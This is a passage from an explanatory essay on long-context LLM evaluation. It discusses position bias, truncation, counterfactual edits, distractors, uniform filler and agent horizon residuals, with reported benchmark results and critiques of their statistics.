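LongBench Pro labels 14 of its 25 tasks "full" and the other 11 "partial". The leading models of 2025 all scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on the full tasks. Length mattered much less for the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of 256,000. But the full and partial groups contain different tasks with different scoring rules, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of combining distant passages. A "full" task also doesn't necessarily require a model to see the whole text at once. One full task is to rank words by how often they occur, which a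 short program can do without a language model.

The piecewise approach suits Oolong's synthetic tasks because each item makes sense by itself. A novel is harder to divide. Suppose a question asks for two scenes that contradict each other and gives no hint of where to look. Splitting the 171,000-token novel into 300-token pieces gives 570 pieces and 570 × 569 / 2 = 162,165 pairs. Comparing every pair would mean reading about 97 million tokens. Taking notes on each piece would require far less reading, but the notes would have to include the detail that causes the contradiction before it was clear which detail that was.

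## Does the score hold under changes that should not matter, and move under changes that should?

Robustness conditions, also called invariance tests, check whether a model keeps its answer when the input changes but the evidence stays the same. Sensitivity tests, such as counterfactual edits, check whether it switches to the new right answer when the evidence changes. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

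A model that answers from its memory of the novel about the burned ledgers will still say Pell if the workshop scene moves from chapter 2 to chapter 9, if 50,000 tokens of unrelated prose come before chapter 1, or if the question becomes "Who set fire to the ledgers?" It will look robust until someone swaps the injuries, which should change the answer.

The table extends this invented example to 100 novels, with one question about each. The first model has memorized 60 of the plots and answers only those questions correctly. The second uses the text of the novels but makes some mistakes.

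| Version of the test | Right answers from memory | Right answers from reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 |
| Evidence moved | 60 | 76 |
| Text padded | 60 | 74 |
| Evidence edited | 0 | 75 |

On moving and padding alone, the first model looks better, because its score never drops.

### Moving the evidence

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and others, 2023) reported that models used a document less reliably when it was in the middle of the input than near either end. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the drop at more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 and repeated the test on newer models. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models answered the same 500 questions with that document placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last. The table shows the best of the five scores minus the worst, in points.

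| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Gaps of two points are hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a model has no preference for any position, but is unsure about 50 of the 500 questions and gets each of those right half the time. Its best and worst scores across positions will still differ by about 1.6 points on average. Position probably has a small real effect too, since most models did slightly better with the document at the beginning or end.

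The comparison with 2023 is also inexact. Li and colleagues used different questions and drew the other 19 documents at random, so few would have resembled the right one.

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the position of the right option can also affect the score. Li and colleagues put the right option first on every question in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, then second, third and fourth. With instructions to think step by step, GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and by 20.8 in Chinese. Long-context benchmarks with multiple-choice questions therefore need to vary the order of the options as well as the position of the evidence.

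In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* to various lengths and inserted invented facts at ten depths. Gemini 2.5 Flash found nearly all the facts at every depth in texts of up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 79% of the questions about stated facts, and its score on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text. Position therefore matters a lot for some models, and according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), its effect also varies with the task and the length of the input.

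Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through each model's longest input in nine different patterns. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions when most of the facts were near the two ends, and none when they were clustered in the middle. They interpret such failures as an inability to combine dispersed facts, and calculate that chance would produce this difference about once in 100,000 tries. But the calculation treats the ten answers as independent, and a single problem could spoil them all because they came from the same input. The facts were also less dispersed when they were clustered in the middle, so a position effect is a simpler explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5's results support their view better, since it scored 20% or less on inferences even when the facts were near the two ends.

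### Moving the question

Moving part of the input sometimes changes the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models school maths problems, each placed at the end or in the middle of a long input that was otherwise filler. Each condition had 50 problems.

MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% when the problem it had to solve came after 64,000 tokens of other maths problems and their solutions, but 8% when it was in the middle of them. Moving the problem made almost no difference to the model's score when the filler was news and encyclopedia text. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, lost 30 points from the same move even with that filler.

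The wrong answers suggest that this happened because the models often solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the right answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. When the target problem comes last, its position helps mark it as the one to solve, but that clue disappears when it has similar problems on both sides.

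Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their usual scores at 8,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with a position effect, but the copy also helps the models identify the target. They concede that their evidence doesn't fully separate sensitivity to position from confusion with similar questions.

When the filler problems included solutions, the newer models GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored within 4 points of their usual results at 64,000 tokens. Without the solutions, the target is harder to pick out, and these three models and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length.

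### Changing the length without deleting the evidence

Comparing short documents with long ones mixes the effect of length with differences in content. A better test keeps the question and the evidence fixed and varies the irrelevant text. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) took this approach in *Same Task, More Tokens*. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Yufeng Du and others found in 2025 that accuracy fell with length even when retrieval was perfect. If models find the evidence and still answer less accurately, the extra text must interfere with how they use it.

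Where a designer adds the text also matters. Adding 50,000 tokens before chapter 1 of the novel would lengthen the input without changing the distance between the two scenes or their distance from the question. Adding the same text between chapters 2 and 30 would also move the scenes further apart.

Shortening an input is riskier, because the cut may remove the evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) measured how much this matters by cutting the same inputs to 75%, 50% and 25% of their length in two ways. Naive truncation deletes the middle and keeps equal amounts of the beginning and end. Distractor-aware truncation first identifies the text the answer depends on, then cuts only from the rest.

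If we cut the novel to 25% by the naive method, we keep only the first and last 21,375 tokens. These happen to include the workshop scene and the fire, so the question about the ledgers can still be answered. A question about an event in chapter 16 would become impossible to answer, and a model's failure on it would look like an effect of length.

Arjmandi could identify the relevant text because the benchmarks were synthetic. In BABILong, a program can recognise the hidden statements by their small vocabulary. In GraphWalks, the input lists the links in a network and the model must find nodes by following links from a starting point, so a program can work out which links might matter. The table shows the BABILong scores on a scale of 0 to 1, with both scores given where the two runs on the full text differed.

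| Model | Full text | 25% left, middle deleted | 25% left, only filler deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

The last column shows almost no change for GPT-5.5, although the middle column alone would suggest that the model does much worse with short inputs. On GraphWalks, naive truncation to 25% lowered the four models' scores by 0.35 to 0.43 points on the same scale. Distractor-aware truncation changed their scores by −0.04 to +0.08, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

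When naive truncation cut the BABILong texts to 25% of their length, all the statements survived in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure overstates how often the answer was lost, because each question depends on only one to three statements. On GraphWalks, the remaining links were enough to find the right answer in 26% of cases.

The gains for Haiku and Sonnet suggest that the filler had distracted them. A quarter of the BABILong texts contained no filler to delete, so if the scores on those stayed the same, the gains on the rest were about 0.11 and 0.14. But both models did so badly on the full texts that length may not be the only problem. The scoring requires an exact match with the first line of the response, so a model that opens with an explanation gets no credit. Shorter inputs may have helped these models follow the required format.

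Oolong was a control, because every item in its lists counts towards the answer. Arjmandi recalculated the right answer after each cut. Neither method reliably changed the scores.

Distractor-aware truncation is hard to apply to a novel because no program can list every passage relevant to a question. Even on the synthetic conversations in the MRCR v2 benchmark, Sonnet's score fell by 0.11 after this truncation. Arjmandi attributes the drop to useful context in the deleted parts.

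### Replacing names

A model might answer correctly by associating words such as "key" and "drawer", without following what happens in the text. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tests for this with short stories in which a character tidies a room by moving up to four objects between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. The model must identify where one of the objects ends up. Some versions use invented words for the objects, such as "kel" for "key". Others use improbable objects, such as a volcano or happiness.

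Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the ordinary version for every model family. To check that the replacements were strange enough to matter, Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models assigned to the stories. Stories with invented words were at least 10¹⁷ times less likely than the ordinary ones, and stories with improbable objects were at least 10⁸ times less likely.

This is stronger evidence than an unchanged score usually provides, because a program chose the containers at random. A model that always guessed the drawer for a key would do badly even on the ordinary stories. But the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, scored 53.5% when choosing between two continuations, and a score so close to chance would probably stay about the same under any replacement.

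The stories are only a few sentences long, and the containers, which are the answers, kept their familiar names. Replacing names in a famous novel may be less effective. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo recognised novels from excerpts with altered names and identified the alterations.

### A true claim and a false one

Karpinska and colleagues tested sensitivity with NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of true and false claims about 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote the claims. In a pair about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is a cure for poisoning.

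The model receives the whole book, on average 127,000 tokens, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing has a 50% chance of getting each claim right and a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of getting the pair right. A model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs. If a model answers "true" with probability t whatever the claim, its expected pair score is t × (1 − t), which is 9% for t = 0.9.

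This may explain why all five open models scored below 25%, with results as low as 3.9%. Some of them also had trouble following the instructions.

But a model can score more than 25% without reading the book. Suppose it guesses what happened in each event, and consistently accepts the claim that matches its guess and rejects the other. It will then get both claims right or both wrong. Even if its guesses are no better than chance, it will average 50% on pairs. A no-text baseline would show how much of the score could come from such guesses.

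GPT-4o had the best score, 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2%, although an earlier version had perfect recall on a needle test with 128,000 tokens. Other readers of the books agreed with 148 of the 152 single-claim labels they checked, or 97.4%. If the four disagreements were all in different pairs, their score on pairs would be about 95%.

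For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much text a reader needs to judge the claims. Nearly half required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models averaged 41.6% on these and 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle. The models' explanations were often inaccurate even when their labels were right, so they probably got some pairs right by luck.

These models are more than two years old, and the leading models of 2026 would probably do much better. But novels from 2023 and 2024 may be in the newer models' training data. NoCha changes the claim and leaves the novel as it is, so a model that has memorized the plot can label both claims correctly without using the text. Testing a new model properly would require newer books.

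### Evidence that contradicts common knowledge

Changing the text makes what a model remembers from training less useful. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* inserts two sentences into book excerpts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. In the ordinary version, one sentence says that a character is vegan and the other says that brandade is made with salted cod. The model must name the character who can't eat brandade. The other version contradicts common knowledge by describing falafel as chickpeas mixed with minced lamb. A similar pair of sentences says that a character is lactose intolerant and that black coffee is brewed in milk.

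The sentence about the character is always in the middle of the text, while the one about the food appears at one of four depths. The instructions tell the model to use only the text, cite every line that supports its answer, and reply "NA" if the text doesn't contain the answer. The table shows averages over the models.

| | Ordinary version | Contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 76.2% | 69.2% |
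| Right answer with complete evidence | 49.9% | 44.0% |

The average gap between right answers and right answers with complete evidence shrank slightly, from 26.3 to 25.2 points, although the abstract describes it as widening. In both versions, more than a third of the right answers lacked complete evidence.

Every model except Gemini 3 Flash gave fewer right answers in the contradictory version. GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, and Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 12 each. GPT-OSS-120B lost 17 or 20 points (the paper contains both figures) from a starting score of 28%. Counting only right answers with complete evidence, the largest drops were about 13 points for GPT-4.1, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9 for o3-mini.

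A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the false claim about falafel. The question implies that somebody can't eat it, and the inserted sentences mention only one character with a dietary restriction. A model could name that character without using the sentence about the food. In the two-sentence tests, Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65% of the time and the one about the food only 21%. It may have taken this shortcut, or it may have relied on prior knowledge of the food's ingredients instead of citing the text.

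The two versions also concern different foods, and the right answer is the vegan character in both. A stricter test would keep the same question but edit the text so that the right answer changes. For example, it could ask whether the vegan can eat the stew served in chapter 5, first with beans in the stew and then with lamb instead.

### Is refusing an absurd premise a failure of reading?

If the text describes falafel as containing lamb and a model replies "NA", it may have missed the sentence, which is a failure of reading, or found it and rejected it, which breaks the instruction to use only the text. But a user might want the model to reject such a claim in a medical record or a food label, where it is more likely to be a mistake.

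Accuracy alone can't separate the two, and citations help only a little. In the contradictory version, the models cited the sentence about the character roughly 7 points less often, even though that sentence was still plausible. They may have found it less often, or they may have replied "NA" more often and cited nothing.

Allowing a model to refuse can lower its score even when nothing in the text is absurd. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked the same questions with and without an instruction to admit when the answer isn't in the text. With the longest input, the instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's score on facts stated in the text from 89% to 72% and raised its score for avoiding invented answers from 73% to 90%. The model had found most of the stated facts without the instruction, so the lower score mainly reflects caution. The other three models lost at most 2 points on stated facts.

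Designers can count refusals separately and then ask the model how the text describes falafel. If the answer mentions the lamb, the model has processed the sentence. Designers can also choose edits that don't conflict with common knowledge, such as swapping whether Pell or Garrow loses a fingertip. Neither character is more likely to lose one, so common sense can't explain a wrong answer after the swap, though memory of the published plot still could.

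## What happens when surface cues point to the wrong passage?

Editing the evidence can expose a model that answers from memory, but not one that finds the evidence by matching words. The word-matching model reports whatever the matching sentence contains, so its answer changes with the edit. To expose it, a test needs a distractor, a passage that matches the question's wording but points to the wrong answer, like Garrow's joke about the burned ledgers.

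In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph in SQuAD, a set of questions about single paragraphs from Wikipedia. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It looks like an answer but is about a different man, number and event. A model that had answered correctly without the added sentence answered "Jeff Dean" with it.

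A program drafted these sentences. It replaced key words in the question with antonyms or related words, so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected any sentence that conflicted with the right answer.

When Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of the added sentence on each question and kept the most damaging, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one version chosen at random, the average was about 47. When one of their four main models changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

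The added sentence might make the question ambiguous, which would make the models' mistakes reasonable. Jia and Liang checked this by testing people on the same paragraphs. People's F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a randomly chosen version of the sentence. It fell to 79.5 with the most damaging version, but much of that drop comes from counting only the worst of several attempts. Someone who errs at random on 3% of attempts has a 14% chance of erring at least once in five. When people answered correctly without the added sentence but wrongly with it, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from that sentence.

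Training on such examples raised one model's F1 on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the extra sentence at the beginning and used different fake answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject names like Jeff Dean. A designer who publishes an adversarial test therefore needs to vary the position and form of the distractors.

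### Evidence that shares no words with the question

A designer can also make word-matching useless in a long text by removing the words that the question and the evidence share. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a needle test. Only about 7% of the words in its questions also occur in the needle, compared with about 90% in the original needle test.

One needle in NoLiMa is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which adds a step.

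The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books, joined in random order so that memory of the books is little help. A snippet might mention another character who has been to Dresden, which would give the question two right answers. Modarressi and colleagues therefore used a model to search the haystacks in pieces of about 250 tokens and flag anything that might answer one of the questions. One of the researchers reviewed the flagged passages, and the team repeated the process until nothing was left to remove. In a trial with needles in 100 random pieces, the model found 99.8% of the needles.

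The table shows results for five of the twelve models. The short-text score combines each question's best result at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens. It is roughly an evidence-only score because it measures whether the model can make the connection when there is little else to read.

| Model | Short text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% |
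| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9% | 32.6% | 13.7% |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models scored less than half as high as they did on short texts, although all twelve had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens.

To find out how much the missing words mattered, Modarressi and colleagues put some of them back. In one version, the question names the landmark itself, as in an ordinary needle test. Another keeps the original question but lists four characters as options, one of them correct. Llama 3.3 70B scored as follows at 32,000 tokens:

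| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Names the landmark | 98.5% |
| One step of association | 56.2% |
| One step, with four names as options | 93.1% |
| Two steps of association | 25.9% |
| Two steps, with four names as options | 87.2% |

The versions with options are more informative than the one that names the landmark, because naming it removes the need for association as well as restoring the match. With options, the model must still connect the opera house with Saxony, but it can look up each name. Guessing explains only a small part of the gain, since 87.2% with four options corresponds to knowing about 83% of the answers under the correction used earlier.

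Words that match the question can also lower a model's score when they appear in an irrelevant passage. One test added a sentence such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", well away from the needle. The question remains unambiguous because the added sentence contains no information about where any character has been. Even so, on short texts, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 93.8% and Llama 3.3's from 97.3% to 84.4%. The effect was worse on longer texts. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens, but with it, only up to 1,000.

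Distance only partly explains why scores fall as the text gets longer. In one experiment, the needle stayed within the last 2,000 tokens while the text before it grew, and scores on the two-step questions still fell. A low NoLiMa score can therefore mean that a model missed evidence close to the question because there was so much other text.

Reasoning before answering helped, but not enough to solve the problem. On the ten hardest needle-question pairs, chosen from the twelve models' results, OpenAI's o1 scored 99.9% on short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues had limited its output to 1,536 tokens, including its reasoning, so it may have failed some questions because it ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

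### Adding rival facts

The newspaper sentence names no character, so a model can't take an answer from it. A distractor that contains a possible answer is more likely to mislead a model, but it is also more likely to make the question ambiguous.

In *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) added such distractors to English and Chinese texts of up to 256,000 words (or characters, in Chinese). They gave GPT-4 a question and its answer and had it write two statements similar to the original fact. Annotators then corrected any statement that contradicted the original. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer, and an annotator changed the name to Albert Beverley. The correction leaves only one right answer, but it weakens the distractor, because a reader can rule it out by the surname alone.

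To guard against memorised answers, the annotators also replaced key words throughout the text, the question and the answer. On one set of questions from Wikipedia, this lowered Yi-6B's score when it answered without the text from 16.1 to 6.1. On the Chinese needle test, ChatGLM3-6B scored 58% on the longest texts with the original wording, even though its window of 32,000 tokens held only about an eighth of each text. It must often have answered correctly without the needle in its window. With the key words replaced, it scored 8.5%.

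The effect of the rival facts is harder to judge. At 16,000 characters, ChatGLM3-6B scored 63% on the original Chinese needle test, 82% with rival facts, 92% with replaced key words, and 0% with both. These results are erratic partly because the test has only one question, repeated with the needle at 200 positions, so a distractor that works on it can ruin the whole score. The distractor "David Beckham" misled Llama-3-8B every time at this length, while the English equivalent did so only 32% of the time.

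Rival facts lowered scores less on larger sets of questions. In texts of 16,000 words, they reduced ChatGLM3-6B's score from 41.5 to 32.0 on one English set and from 28.5 to 27.1 on a multi-hop set. The effect was smaller in longer texts, partly because the models' scores were already low. Yuan and colleagues also cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's context window, which removed some of the rival facts.

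### Near misses in a long list

Much stronger models fail when the wrong candidates are similar enough to the target. Jain and Velingker (2026) found this in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, using a very simple task. The model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens) and has to find the only run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order.

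A decoy is a run that would be in order if two of its strings changed places. For example:

bnvqhsle, mjulzqve, gxtmacfi, rkdwypoz, wyhbnrts

The run starts with b and ends with w, but the third string should come before the second. Jain and Velingker added eight decoys to each list, scattered through it or clustered around the target. They also made lists from the words of real documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort, on 100 lists per condition.

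| List | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, clustered decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Document words, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Document words, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Document words, clustered decoys | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Eight decoys reduced all three models' scores on random strings to almost zero. Most failures occurred because the models ran out of output tokens, not because the decoys misled them. Jain and Velingker had limited output to 16,384 tokens. When they raised the limit to 128,000 for GPT-5.4, its score without decoys rose from 62% to 92%, but its score with scattered decoys barely changed.

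The amount of checking matters even without decoys. Another such version used shorter strings, so 60,000 fit in the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 10%, even with the larger output limit.

But extra checking doesn't explain the effect of the decoys well either. Any five random strings are equally likely to be in each of 120 orders, so a list of 26,000 should already contain about 217 accidental runs with exactly the same flaw as the decoy above. The eight planted decoys add less than 4% to that number. Something else about them, or about the lists that contain them, may have made the task harder. Counting how many wrong answers were decoys, as Jia and Liang did with their added sentences, would help to find out what it was.

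If the models couldn't distinguish a sorted run from a nearly sorted one, they should also have failed when the decoys were clustered. But clustering makes the target easier to find, because nine runs in almost alphabetical order stand out from random strings.

A related task shows that a high score without decoys can depend on a shortcut. Models have to find every run of five neighbouring words in which each word meets its own condition, such as starting with two particular letters. Opus 4.6 scored 99% and GPT-5.4 scored 93%, but Jain and Velingker had removed all other words that met any of the five conditions, so a single match was enough to locate the target. When they changed the list so that about 5% of the words met each condition, the scores fell to 7% and 5%. This change removed the shortcut, but it also gave the models far more to check. In every 10,000 words, about 500 now met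 the first condition, and about 25 of those came just before a word that met the second.

To separate errors caused by a distractor's misleading cues from other errors, a benchmark designer can replace the distractor with neutral text of the same length and compare how often the model gives the wrong answer the distractor suggests. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about novels correctly when the added passage is about the weather, and 62 when it is a joke like Garrow's, whose subject is a wrong answer. If the number of answers naming the joke's subject rises from 5 to 21, the misleading cue accounts for 16 of the 18 lost answers. If it rises only from 5 to 9, most of the loss has some other cause.

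Yes/no questions need another control, because distractors may make a model more likely to answer "no" regardless of the evidence. Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* uses a prompt that keeps the distractors, format and length but removes the content of the evidence. The model's answers to this prompt show how far it leans towards one answer without the evidence.

### Filler that looks like the evidence

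Scattered decoys did much less harm in the lists of document words. Jain and Velingker suggest that natural words help models tell the decoys apart. The lists kept each document's words in their original order, so most of the text still read as prose. A decoy's words came from all over the document and were in almost alphabetical order, which makes it easy to recognise as an insertion.

A model may also be able to find inserted evidence from surface cues alone. In the original needle test, it could pick out the sentence about a sandwich without using the question, because the sentence doesn't fit the surrounding text. NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the inserted sentence, or needle, but leaves other cues. Its needles begin with a word or phrase such as "Actually" and end with a line break.

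*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids such cues by using the same kind of text for the evidence and the filler. Its benchmark, LongBioBench, consists of invented biographies, with about 1,250 in a 128,000-token input. Each gives a person's date and place of birth, hobby, university, subject of study and city of work. In the simplest task, the model has to report one of these facts about one person. Two models failed when they received only the questions, as expected, since the people don't exist.

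Yang and colleagues measured how much the uniform text mattered by keeping the biographies needed for the answer and replacing the others with essays by Paul Graham, the usual filler in needle tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did better with the essays, with a gap of 7.9% when it had to find one fact and gaps of 28.3% and 88.9% on harder tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the mismatch between evidence and filler as tasks get harder.

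The scoring alone could produce much of this growth, because when a question asks for several facts, the model gets credit only if all of them are right. Suppose it finds each fact 99% of the time among essays and 91% of the time among biographies. With ten independent facts, it gets them all right 90% of the time among essays (0.99¹⁰) and 39% of the time among biographies (0.91¹⁰). The gap grows from 8 points to 51, although the model relies on the mismatch no more than before.

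The comparison also changes both style and the number of rival answers, because the essays differ from the evidence in style and mention no hobbies, whereas the other biographies contain hundreds of rival hobbies. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of rivals separately. They kept the length fixed and found that accuracy fell as more of the other biographies included the kind of fact in question. A designer could isolate the effect of style by comparing the essays with biographies that never mention a hobby.

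Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, takes uniform text further and uses a computer to prove that the filler doesn't change the answer. The input is a numbered list of up to 2,048 simple statements, about 25,000 tokens in all. The model also receives a claim and has to give the numbers of the statements that together contradict it. For example:

- L0: Everyone who is happy is rich.
- L1: Mary is happy.
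- L2: Nina is rich.

If the claim is that Mary is not rich, the answer is L0 and L1.

Random statements soon contradict one another, so Sileo built the lists in stages. A program merged two smaller lists and passed the result to a theorem prover, which uses formal logic to find contradictions. If the prover found one, the program deleted one of the statements responsible and checked again. Sileo then tested the evidence for each claim by removing one statement at a time. If the rest of the list still contradicted the claim, the removed statement was unnecessary, and Sileo discarded the example. Each remaining example therefore has exactly one right answer, which human checking can't guarantee for a novel.

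The models had near-perfect scores on ordinary needle tests of at least 32,000 tokens, but they did badly here. Sileo scored each answer by dividing the number of right statements the model chose by the number of different statements in its answer and the right answer combined. If a question needs two statements, choosing one right and one wrong scores a third. No model averaged more than 20% on such questions with 1,024 statements. Scores were higher when sentences from Paul Graham's essays replaced the uniform filler. Gemini 1.5 Flash was clearly better than the others at finding a single needed statement, but only with the uniform filler.

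Some errors don't fit the idea that models can easily ignore the essays. When asked what contradicts the claim that Jewell often travels within the country, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose an essay sentence about opening "a real can of worms". Sileo found that models often made this kind of mistake. With uniform filler, many wrong choices shared words with the claim. For a claim about Marvin, one wrong choice was a statement that Michelle and Marvin hate each other. But for a claim about David and Christopher, Gemini chose a statement about Kathleen and Tamara. It may have found the right statement but given the wrong number for it.

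Uniform filler also gives the model more to check, because any statement might combine with another to contradict the claim. In one version, Sileo hid the claim among the other statements, so the model had to find a contradiction without knowing what it was about. This version was hard even when the filler was essays.

Real documents often contain passages that are easily confused with one another, even if few people will ever need to find five sorted strings among 26,000. Successive drafts of a contract repeat most of their clauses, and a hospital's records describe many patients with the same illness. Designers can also use natural material as filler, as in UTILMEM, which places the relevant conversations among dozens of others. Yang and colleagues compared 12 models' scores on LongBioBench with their scores on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.85 with HELMET, a collection of more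 realistic tasks, and 0.56 with RULER. This suggests that LongBioBench's invented biographies test something useful, although models that are better in general will tend to score higher on both benchmarks even if the two test different skills.

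## When an agent fails a long task, is the length to blame?

In the tests described so far, the model receives a finished text. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to search, run programs or edit files. It produces much of its own context, so its mistakes stay in the transcript and continue to affect the files it works with.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but this alone doesn't show that they lose track of what happened earlier. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other factors that could also explain the higher failure rate. More steps mean more chances for an ordinary error, even if no step is harder than in a short task. Long tasks may also contain steps that are harder in themselves. The agent's history is to blame only if it makes later steps harder than they would otherwise be.

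### Predicting the full run from its parts

Peng and colleagues propose a control that estimates how much failure ordinary errors would cause. The designer divides the task into stages, each with a clear test of completion, such as finding a bug or updating the code that depends on a fix. The agent then attempts each stage from a checkpoint, a saved state in which the earlier stages are complete. If qᵢ is its success rate on stage i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

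P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent also attempts the whole task from start to finish, which gives P_observed. The horizon residual compares the two:

Horizon residual = log(P_expected / P_observed)

Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and the agent makes each one 80% of the time from a checkpoint. It should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of full runs, so a 41% success rate would not indicate a special problem with long tasks. If the rate is only 10%, the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from the separate repairs, and the residual is log(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41 nats. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run than expected, perhaps because it learns something useful along the way.

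The residual can also show where the loss appears. If rᵢ is the success rate on stage i in full runs that have passed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of log(qᵢ / rᵢ) over the stages. In the example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The largest loss is then at the third repair, where the success rate falls from 80% to 44%. But the cause may lie earlier, for example in a careless first repair to a file that the agent doesn't need again until the third repair.

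Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each stage and 50 full runs, an approximate formula from Peng and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 nats for the residual in the example. This means the true shortfall could be anywhere from a factor of 1.7 to 10. The interval is this wide mostly because the estimate of P_observed is based on five successes.

Designers also have to multiply the success rates of the repairs within each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose each task requires four repairs, and an agent makes every repair in the easy half of the tasks and 60% of the repairs in the hard half. It should complete all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. Averaging first gives a repair rate of 80%, which would predict only 41%.

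Peng and colleagues ran no experiments. None of the nine studies they compared carried out the whole procedure, though several measured parts of it.

### Mistakes in the transcript

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's history makes later steps harder. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it sees one word and adds that word's number to a running total.

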